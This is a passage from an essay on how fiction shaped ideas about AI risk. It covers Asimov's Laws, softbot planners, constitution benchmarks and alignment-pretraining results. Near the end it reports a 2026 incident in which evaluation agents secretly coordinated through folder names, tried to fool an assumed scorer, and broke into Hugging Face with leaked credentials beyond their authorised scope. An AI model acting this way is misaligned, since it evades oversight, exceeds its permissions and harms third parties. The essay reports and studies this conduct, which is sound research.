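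A few days later, Robin withholds information about a robbery from Ben because it might disappoint him. Ben says he will suffer more if he doesn't hear it. Robin announces an irreconcilable conflict and deletes the file, then every other file that could conceivably upset anyone, until it has erased its own mind. When Ben proposes adding the Third Law, Brian answers that "simple commandments just don't work" with machines this clever.

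Minsky borrowed specific plot details here as well as a general theme. The ending closely follows "Liar!", in which Herbie breaks down because he can't speak or stay silent without hurting someone. The trick with the plate resembles Calvin's example of the dropped weight in "Little Lost Robot", since each robot does in two steps what it couldn't do in one. The ruined laboratory is closer to Williamson's blunted household than to anything in Asimov, though Minsky names only Asimov in the chapters. Coincidence is unlikely, because the details are so specific and the introduction mentions Asimov by name.

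The chapters show that Minsky, a leading AI researcher, had thought about the Laws in enough detail to work out several ways in which they would fail. He also gave Robin a kind of motive that Asimov's early robots mostly lack, since Robin fights the off switch only to finish a game of chess. Minsky invented Robin just as Asimov invented Herbie, so the chapters don't show that real machines would behave like Robin.

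### Vinge on both sides

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction novels. His 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", was about the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. As Burden and colleagues point out, he relied heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote more about what might follow it, including the physical extinction of the human race.

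Vinge argued that people could not keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. At that rate, if a master took one minute to consider a request, the prisoner would have nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, within a few years of his own time, could offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

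Vinge considered building rules into the machine, with Asimov's Laws as his example, but argued against it. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He took his main argument from Good, a scientist who had said that science fiction writers made the point more often than scientists did. Fiction and research had become hard to separate by this time. Vinge's *True Names* had already given Minsky an example of a program with ambitions of its own.

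### Muehlhauser's timeline

Muehlhauser posted his timeline on the forum Less Wrong in March 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute, a research organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Four of the timeline's thirteen entries, which are dated from 1863 to 1993, begin with a play, a story or a novel. In the 1947 entry, he credits "With Folded Hands" with two ideas, the fragility and complexity of human values, and "perverse instantiation".

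Both terms came much later than the story. To say that human values are complex and fragile means that no simple rule captures everything people care about, and that a machine whose goals left out even one important part of those values could produce a world nobody would want. Perverse instantiation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a machine achieving its goal in an unexpected and harmful way. Burden and colleagues give the example of a system that solves world hunger by killing hungry people.

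Muehlhauser summarizes the plot accurately except for one detail. He says the humanoids lobotomize people who resist, but they also treat people who are merely unhappy, and they don't always use surgery. The story also supports his claim that the rules had unintended consequences, since Sledge says so himself.

The term "perverse instantiation" fits only half of the Prime Directive, because the humanoids follow the order to guard people but stop following the order to obey them. It would fit the story better if Sledge had told them only to guard people.

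Muehlhauser reads the most into the story when he explains why the Directive went wrong. He attributes the result to the fragility and complexity of human values, citing a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky and a 2012 paper he co-wrote. No character in the story offers this explanation. Sledge comes closest, since he wants to change the Directive to let people take risks. That would add one missing value, but he never suggests that others might be missing. Williamson's own notes describe a different idea, a machine so perfect that it becomes perfectly destructive.

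Readers can reasonably use a later idea to understand an earlier story, just as a doctor may recognise a disease from the symptoms described in a medieval chronicle. But Williamson should be credited only with what he described, which was a world where machines protect people from harm and neglect nearly everything else they value. The theory that human values are too complex for any short instruction came later.

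Muehlhauser's timeline of who thought of what oddly leaves out Wiener, who had stated the problem of misspecified goals in plain prose by 1960. It lists "The Last Evolution" only as further reading on Butler, although the story belongs at least as well with Good.

Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, writes that the ideas developed as they "passed from mind to mind", but a list of dates can't show that. When a reader asked what the exercise was for, he replied that the history could reduce hero worship and help to show how often people reach such conclusions independently. The dates can't show that either. Good's and Williamson's ideas count as separate discoveries only if Good hadn't read Williamson, and the timeline would look the same whether he had or not.

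Minsky's afterword of 1984 seems to be the earliest text in the following table to name a story from the 1940s magazines.

| Person | Text | Story cited | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Radio talk, 1951 | Butler's *Erewhon* | Cited |
| Good | IBM lecture, printed 1959 | None | "The Last Evolution" and "With Folded Hands" merely came first |
| Wiener | Article in *Science*, 1960 | "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", "The Monkey's Paw", a tale from the *Arabian Nights* | Cited |
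| Wiener | *God and Golem, Inc.*, 1964 | The same tales and *R.U.R.* | Cited |
| Good | Paper on ultraintelligent machines, 1965 | One science fiction story, without its title | Cited |
| Minsky | Afterword to *True Names*, 1984 | "With Folded Hands", *Colossus*, "The Monkey's Paw" and others | Cited |
| Minsky | Cut chapters of *The Turing Option*, 1992 | Asimov's First and Third Laws | Cited, with close parallels to "Liar!" |
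| Minsky | Later recollection | "Runaround" | Influence reported, on his interest in minds |
| Vinge | Essay on the singularity, 1993 | Asimov's Laws | Cited |
| Muehlhauser | Timeline, 2012 | "With Folded Hands" | Cited, as a story that came first |

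## The Three Laws as a design for real machines

In Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Golden Fleece* (1990), a starship's computer commits murder. Readers kept asking him what had happened to Asimov's Three Laws, which they thought guided AI research. Sawyer (1991) replied in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* that the Laws did not guide this research. Minsky made a related point a year later with Robin, a robot that wrecks a laboratory while obeying the First Law. But some computer scientists did ask what it would take to build the Laws into a working system.

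### From three laws to seven

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, treated the stories as thought experiments in engineering. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on information systems, wanted to know whether any set of rules could reliably control a partly independent machine. He thought the Laws were familiar enough to influence working roboticists, perhaps without their noticing. One of his examples is Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot and reportedly traced his interest to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. (Engelberger was 25 when the book came out, so he may have read the stories in magazines or misremembered his age.)

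Asimov had already built plots around many of the weaknesses on Clarke's list, but Clarke also found one that Asimov apparently never examined. If a burglar tells a robot guard to do absolutely nothing until he calls it, and the order suspends the Laws too, that one sentence disables the guard. Clarke also imagined a man who threatens to kill himself unless a robot injures somebody else, which leaves the robot no way to keep the First Law. In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knew it was doing harm.

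Clarke then wrote down the extra rules that the stories seem to assume. One forbids a robot to act unless the Laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot without them. Others require robots to do their assigned jobs and to obey and protect the robots that supervise them. These additions and the Zeroth Law bring the total to seven. That raises the number of pairs of laws that can conflict from three to twenty-one. Clarke warned that the longer list would create new problems.

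He concluded that Asimov's stories disprove the idea they started from, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. His evidence shows only that the sets he considered have gaps. Traffic laws also have gaps, but they still prevent many accidents. His practical advice is more convincing. He wanted designers to use the Laws as guidelines, auditors to check that any built-in rules were still working, and legislators to settle in advance who was liable for damage. He also noticed that the Laws protect everybody equally, whereas an organisation normally designs a computer system for its own benefit.

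### Files that nobody had backed up

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to put part of the First Law into a program. They worked at the University of Washington on "softbots", software robots that carry out a user's requests by giving commands to a computer. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might do so by deleting irreplaceable files. The goal is misspecified because the user never mentioned wanting to keep those files.

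A softbot of this kind relies on a planner, a program that has a description of the world, a list of possible actions and their effects, and a goal. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and anything the goal doesn't mention is unimportant to it. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of instruction:

- *dont-disturb(C)* means that if condition C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan.
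- *restore(C)* means that if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the user's goal requires it to be false.

To protect files, the condition C in a dont-disturb instruction could be that every file is either on tape or still on the disk. The planner only has to avoid making things worse, and doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong. Any number of these instructions are compatible, because a planner that did nothing would satisfy them all.

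Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks whether the action could break a dont-disturb instruction. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, which nobody has copied to tape. It has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow* the problem, if the file was already missing at the start. It wasn't.
2. *Confront* it, if the action does damage only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances don't arise. Deleting a file always removes it, so this doesn't help.
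3. *Evade* it, by making the other half of the condition true. The softbot can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free some space.

The instructions follow a strict ranking, with dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it. The top two levels correspond to Asimov's First and Second Laws. Weld and Etzioni chose ranking partly because it takes little computation, whereas a planner that weighed harms against benefits might have to compare every possible plan to find the best. Strict ranking has the usual drawback of ruling out trade-offs. If the tape drive is broken, the softbot will refuse to delete one worthless file even to make room for a thousand valuable ones.

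Weld and Etzioni did not define harm. Their planner protects whatever someone has told it to protect, and it cannot give a thesis priority over a shopping list. It also assumes that its information is complete and correct, that nothing else is changing the world, and that every action has predictable effects. None of these assumptions would have held for Speedy on Mercury. Weld and Etzioni admitted these limits and said they were only illustrating the technical problems the First Law raises.

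Weld and Etzioni only sketched an approach to the clause about inaction. A program could apply the same instructions to everyone's actions and try to stop people from doing damage, much as a computer requests confirmation before deleting all your files. But it would lack information about other people's goals, so it might tidy up while somebody was still working. It might also neglect its own work to keep checking for danger. Weld and Etzioni guessed that such vigilance would be extremely annoying to users, as it was to Underhill's family.

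### A campaign timed to a film

Ten years later, the Singularity Institute used the Laws as an example of how not to make AI safe. On 15 July 2004, the day before 20th Century Fox released the film *I, Robot*, the institute announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", with articles, a blog and weekly polls. The press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), called the film's constraints on robots "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking" as an approach to moral AI.

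The Institute had explained in May that it chose the Laws as its target because they represented a popular view of how to build a moral machine, according to *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), a blog's copy of the first announcement. It also said that it hoped to continue Asimov's own tradition of examining their flaws, so it was criticising people who believed in the Laws. The film also gave the small organisation, then four years old, a chance to reach the public. The film's plot already illustrated part of the Institute's argument, since the villain is a central computer that decides to protect humanity by taking control of it.

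Michael Anissimov, the Institute's advocacy director, argued that any set of rules would have conflicts and grey areas. Inside Science also quotes a 2004 essay in which he wrote that it is hard to turn a set of statements into a mind that follows or believes them. The second point matters more, because better wording could remove some grey areas but not make a machine follow the rules.

The Institute wanted to build a mind that had good goals from the beginning, and Yudkowsky (2001) had described the features he thought such a mind would need in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Emerson promised a mind that was "humane in nature". But "humane" needs a definition as much as "harm" does, so the first objection to the Laws also applied to this alternative.

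People kept raising the question. In March 2011, someone who had skimmed the best-known articles for a rebuttal and found none asked it in the forum post *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* A reply explained that a machine built to maximize something will treat any rule that restricts it as an obstacle, and will find a way around the rule if it is clever enough.

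That describes Minsky's Robin and its censor well. It fits Asimov's robots less well, because the Laws are built into their motives, and Speedy, for example, isn't looking for a way around the Third Law.

### Rules for the people in charge

Military buyers had a different objection to the Laws. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, pointed out that armed forces were paying for robots that could kill, would not obey just anybody, and could go on missions that might destroy them, which is nearly the opposite of all three Laws. Singer also quoted Rodney Brooks of iRobot, a company named after Asimov's book, who said he couldn't build the Laws into its robots. The roboticist Daniel Wilson complained that the Laws were in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?"

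Robin Murphy, an engineer who worked with rescue robots, had met people who thought they had built the Three Laws into real machines. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, she recalls a researcher who told the press that his robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding sources of heat, and would presumably have avoided a radiator too.

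In 2009 Murphy and David Woods, who studied how people work with automated systems, proposed three replacement laws. In summary:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the first two laws.

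Murphy and Woods's first law applies to people because a robot is legally a product, and after an accident the courts will look for whoever made, owned or supervised it. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like those in aircraft, and to stop or return home when they lose their signal. They also criticised colleagues who ignored regulations. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out without all the necessary permits to have a car drive itself across America, and had to stop in Kansas.

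Their second law lets a robot ignore a hacker, or ask a stranger to have a superior confirm an order. This returns to the restriction in the magazine version of "Runaround", in which robots obeyed only "qualified human beings".

The new laws don't define harm either, but they leave the details to regulators and professional bodies, which can revise their standards after an accident. This is an advantage over a law built into a robot's brain at the factory. The arrangement works only while people can still judge what the machine is doing and take over from it, which Byerley could no longer do with the Machines.

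### Rules that a machine can read

Wilson's question now has an answer, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, can work with rules written in English. Developers call such a set of rules a *constitution* and use it in two main ways. They can have a model criticise and revise its own answers according to the rules, then train it further on the results. They can also put the rules in front of each request.

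Asimov's company wires the Laws into a positronic brain, but neither of these methods wires a rule into a real machine. Training makes some answers more likely than others, and the effect of a rule in the prompt depends on how the model interprets it. The model may sensibly fill in what the rule leaves out, or it may misapply a good rule.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of reading. The system, which used Google's model Gemini, correctly objected to using a knife on somebody's hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

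The team generated rules from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as putting a chainsaw on a table or a child beside a robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids a robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. For test questions, the team also had the model imagine situations based on reports of about 338,000 injuries treated in American hospitals in 2023.

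Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) took the situations in *SciFi-Benchmark* from fiction. They prompted a model to list works in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical decision, and got 824 films, programmes, novels and scientific books. The model then described the key moments from memory and generated alternative decisions, which produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers. Its descriptions contained mistakes. For example, one described Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, as wanting to save the planet rather than fearing humans.

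Three people rated the answers to 51 of these questions, from six works including *R.U.R.* and "Runaround". The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Gemini judged whether each answer broke its constitution, and the researchers counted how often its judgments matched the human ratings. In a second, "adversary" test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow the constitution. The table compares the results with those on the wider benchmark, which adds the photographs, the injuries and other dilemmas.

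| Rules given to Gemini | Fiction, normal | Fiction, adversary | Wider benchmark, normal | Wider benchmark, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% | 83.0% | 56.5% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% | 85.8% | 81.4% |

Asimov's Laws did surprisingly well on the normal fiction test, scoring 172 out of 189 (91.0 per cent). The 128 generated rules scored 173, but they take up more than 300,000 characters, compared with 370 for the Laws. The comparison with no rules is less fair, because without a constitution the model had to answer a vaguer question, whether an action was desirable.

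The generated rules did much better in the adversary test. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because specific rules depend less on the model's judgement of right and wrong. A model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area without a concept of harm, but it needs one to apply the First Law. Over both modes of the wider benchmark, the best set, which consisted of 128 rules generated from the photographs, averaged 84.3 per cent, against 75.1 for Asimov's Laws.

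On the hospital questions, the effect of adding the Three Laws depended on the model. Gemini's score fell from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent.

The amended Laws show the risk of improving rules by adding exceptions. Read strictly, the First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. Sermanet and colleagues show a model correcting this by telling the robot to minimise harm. Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines have similar exceptions. One round of amendment gave the Laws the highest score in the table on the normal fiction test but lowered their scores in the other three columns. An exception that requires judgement probably gives a model with reversed values more opportunities to go wrong.

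*SciFi-Benchmark* contrasts the models' high scores with those of the machines in the stories, which matched the human ratings only 21.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is weak because writers need something to go wrong in their stories. The researchers also dispute Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips after being told to make them. They think any AI with broad enough abilities to do this would probably have the common sense to see that nobody wanted that.

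Their test is evidence against the fear of a machine that is powerful but too stupid to understand its orders. It is much weaker evidence against the fear of a machine that understands its orders and pursues something else, because Gemini only had to judge actions that other people or models had described. A model that judges actions correctly may still act badly itself. The researchers list deception and hidden goals among the dangers their test doesn't cover.

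### Requirements and blueprints

The complaint that nobody has defined harm is weaker now than in 1994, because Gemini has a workable concept of harm even though nobody wrote a definition for it. However, a few lines of text can make the model reverse that concept.

Competition is a more serious omission. Asimov's U.S. Robots dominates its market, and Clarke notes that it leases its robots instead of selling them, so it can withdraw old models. The military customers Singer describes can buy from other suppliers, so a supplier that insisted on the First Law would lose the order. Vinge had made a more general version of this argument in 1993.

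The Laws also don't prevent a robot's idea of a human being from changing. Asimov wrote about this himself in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which robots decide to obey whichever human beings are most fit to give orders. They conclude that a person's shape is irrelevant to this, and one robot recognises another as the fittest human being it knows. Asimov was therefore aware of the problem, though he didn't offer a rule that would prevent it.

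Asimov's defenders can go further and say that he wrote the Laws to fail. Clarke quotes him as saying they had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed, and that to his great relief he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. Critics who point out that the Laws can go wrong are repeating what the stories already show.

This is a good defence of Asimov, but it doesn't help Sawyer's readers, who thought that researchers were using the Laws. Asimov also saw the Laws as more than a source of plots, since he wrote in 1981 that they apply to every tool. The two views are compatible if the Laws are requirements rather than a design. A requirement that a bridge carry forty lorries can be sensible even though nobody could build the bridge from that requirement alone.

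## Whether a warning is weaker for having appeared in fiction

People who think AI-risk concerns are exaggerated often call them science fiction. The phrase can mean that the feared events are far-fetched, that people fear them only because they have seen them in films, or that imaginary dangers distract from real ones.

Burden and colleagues recall that in *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Yet the same book gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) argued that there is "no real menace by robots" and that the fear comes from history and religion. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two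 co-authors objected to an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. They wrote that people should worry about companies exploiting workers and taking data, not about imaginary "powerful digital minds".

On the other side, Burden and colleagues argued in the same year that the risks go far beyond "mere cautionary tales of human hubris". In August 2026, one of the people who investigated a real break-in by AI agents wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot".

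### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes AI is dangerous, wrote one of the fullest attacks on using stories as evidence for this. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He opens his 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Read the Sequences), by complaining that more than half the time he mentioned advanced AI, people immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

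Yudkowsky's main objection is that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can give several outcomes with a probability for each, but a novelist has to choose one and describe it in detail. He wrote a parody of a story told in probabilities, in which the hero boarding an alien ship has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying a crowbar.

Details make a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on six independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the whole plot has one chance in 64 of coming true, although a reader will probably find it more convincing than a bare outline.

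A story can focus people on the wrong possibility even when they reject it. Yudkowsky explains this in terms of *bits* of evidence. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so it takes ten bits to single out one possibility from 1,024. Somebody who asks whether AI will behave as it does in *The Matrix* has singled out one possibility without any such evidence. Even if they conclude "probably not", they have still ignored the other 1,023.

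Yudkowsky also argues that people treat films as though they were historical cases. They answer an argument about AI by asking whether it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, even though nobody hid in a shelter on the date of the film's nuclear war. He admits to doing this himself. When somebody cited a weak character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character.

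That slip is a better argument than his claim that glimpsing a single word can strongly affect people's estimates of probability. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known experiments of this kind. The essay doesn't measure how much films change anyone's opinion of AI.

Because stories need conflict, they exaggerate some disasters and neglect others. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that films don't show humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no successors, because this wouldn't be much fun to watch. Even in "The Last Evolution", where humanity dies out, a machine survives to narrate. Writers favour disasters that people can fight and somebody can describe afterwards, so readers may worry too much about robot armies and too little about a failure that gives nobody time to react.

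Scholars who study stories about AI have found as much hope in them as fear. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer | Ceasing to be human |
| A life free of work | Becoming unnecessary |
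| Machines that satisfy every desire | Losing interest in other people |
| Power over others | The machines rebel |

Williamson's humanoids offer the people of Two Rivers a life free of work, but also make them unnecessary. In *R.U.R.*, Domin also wants to abolish work, but the robots rebel. These pairings of hope and fear reflect what people want from machines and what they dread losing, so they are better evidence about people than about how a machine would behave.

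Gebru and Bender's complaint about attention doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. A regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to two places at once, and may reasonably start with harms that have already happened. But this argument about priorities would apply equally to a distant risk that had never appeared in fiction.

### Where the fear came from

Barthelmess and Furbach argue that people haven't always feared artificial beings. In the *Iliad*, golden handmaids with sense and speech work for the god Hephaestus. In the eighteenth century, crowds admired automata that could write letters or play music. Barthelmess and Furbach trace the fear to religion and the industrial revolution. In the Bible, God punishes people who try to be like him, and in one version of the Jewish legend of the Golem, a rabbi's clay servant becomes a monster when he forgets to deactivate it for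 the Sabbath. The industrial revolution gave European workers good reason to hate machines. The two writers argue that Japan, which made a hero of the robot child Astro Boy, had neither experience.

The contrast with Japan is doubtful. Experiments with Japanese and American university staff found no difference in attitude, though such highly educated people may not have been typical.

Even if the fear of robots came from science fiction, that doesn't show that robots are harmless. Many people fear snakes before they ever encounter one, but some snakes are venomous, and explaining where the fear came from doesn't help anyone identify them.

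The origin of a fear matters when someone offers the fear itself as evidence. If people would fear robots whether or not robots were dangerous, a poll showing that most people fear them would not be evidence of danger, and neither would a long list of frightening stories. LessWrong's wiki has a history that runs from Butler through Čapek, Campbell and Asimov to Turing and Good, and a reader might take its length as a sign that the worry must be right. Barthelmess and Furbach have a fair reply to that reader, but not to Wiener, who started from a real checkers program that beat the man who wrote it.

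Near the end of their essay, they discuss armed drones and propose a ban on robots that violate Asimov's First Law, similar to the treaty against chemical weapons. The proposal is consistent with "no real menace" only if all the danger comes from the people who give the orders, which they assume without argument.

### From "guard men from harm" to confinement

The humanoids in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" are told to "guard men from harm," and they confine people because they put protection above obedience and accept no risk that they can prevent. If an engineer claimed that this instruction could only be good for people, the story would be enough to prove him wrong, even though it is fiction, because it describes a harmful way to follow the instruction. The story doesn't show how often a real machine would interpret the instruction that way.

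The harmful reading follows from the instruction even without the things Williamson invented, such as Wing IV, the instant beams and the ruined planet. The rebels' resistance in the sequel does depend on his inventions, since without telepathy and teleportation the rebels have no advantage over the humanoids.

How likely the outcome is depends on at least four conditions. The builders must rank protection first and set no level of acceptable risk. The machine must be powerful enough to enforce its bans, and people must be unable to correct it. If the conditions were independent and each had a one in five chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 625. If each had a four in five chance, it would be about 41 per cent. The conditions are probably not independent, since a builder who overlooks one problem may well overlook another. Williamson gives no reason to prefer either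 figure. He also had a reason to make all four conditions hold, because his plot depended on the humanoids forbidding ordinary activities, such as Aurora cooking her own dinner.

Vivid details can mislead readers about how likely confinement is. Remembering the bandages on Sledge's head may make confinement feel likely, and finding the humanoids silly may make it feel impossible, but neither reaction is evidence about the four conditions.

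Researchers also invent cases like this. Burden and colleagues describe a version of Bostrom's paperclip example in which someone tells a machine to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. Because the machine can never be certain of its count, it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the whole planet into counting equipment. A humanoid told to prevent only serious harm might have the same problem, since it could never be sure that a bruise wasn't a sign of a serious injury. The paperclip machine appears in a scholarly book, but it is as imaginary as Sledge's robots and has the same limits as evidence.

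Researchers can measure how often such readings occur only by testing real systems. When Google's Gemini objected to a robot cutting a banana, for example, the researchers could count how often it made similar mistakes.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about dangerous machines may now influence how real machines behave, an effect that Asimov and Williamson could not have considered in the 1940s. Language models learn from text that includes fiction about robots that turn on people, and a model told to act as an AI assistant might base its behaviour on those stories. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what people want from the system.

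In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how models behaved after further training on invented documents that described an AI cheating to get higher scores but did not show how to cheat. The models cheated more, although standard training afterwards removed the worst of this behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started earlier in the process. They compared four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which differed in what they had read about AI:

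- One learned from ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, including those about fictional machines such as HAL. The filter caught about 9 per cent of the main training text.
- Another learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave badly.
- The last learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave well.

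In the last two versions, the invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the text. They included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers'. Some of the questions came from articles and similar sources, and the researchers had based the invented documents on these. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers had written no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

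| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and only on the questions they had been written to match. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect on both sets of questions.

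Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on documents about good behaviour. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to suppress in later training. But when they added these documents only towards the end of the first stage, some of the harm lasted.

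The study doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and research about AI along with the stories, so removing any of these could have caused the fall from 45 to 31 per cent. The invented documents also mixed several kinds of writing.

One side experiment did use only stories. Tice and colleagues added a kindly AI to 5,219 out-of-copyright stories, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. In another 28,872 stories, a virtuous being with its own special name followed a list of good principles. Both sets worked much less well than the direct descriptions of good behaviour. Tice and colleagues point out that much of the text in stories describes scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not connect a story about Huckleberry Finn with a question about deceiving its developers.

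The results don't show that frightening stories are harmless, because the team didn't run the opposite experiment, with nothing but stories about bad robots. The questions tested which option a model picks, not what it does with tools and several days to use them. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and training was too expensive for the team to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

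### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, which tests AI systems, had sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher to work at OpenAI for six days.

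METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave each agent a piece of software to break into through one particular weakness. The agent had to bring back a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't let anyone reach the flag.

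OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared a store of software packages. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages there as folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, but OpenAI wasn't running one, and submitting the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

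The agents searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login details on the internet, and the next day others ran their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Most of the important ones stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons. An agent could have more than one.

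| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer or get its code. These figures are rough because METR didn't have time to check the labels closely. Its analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that the report discloses any omission important to its conclusions.

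On this evidence, the agents resemble Leinster's Joe, who only wants to answer questions well, more than Čapek's Radius, who wants to be master over people. Minsky's chess-playing Robin is closer still, because it also works around a safeguard to complete a task. Williamson's humanoids are a poor match, because nobody had asked the agents to protect anyone.

The agents also did not fight for survival as the watchbirds do. Some gave up their chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. One agreed to try to crash its target software after another agent warned it to accept "permadeath".

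They also understood their instructions better than many of the machines in the stories, but knowing what people wanted was not enough to stop them. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be manipulative. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

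METR did not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so its report cannot show whether any of it came from fiction. Some of it has a more ordinary explanation, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain situations. According to The Decoder, METR says it would help to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, much as Tice and colleagues did with their small models.

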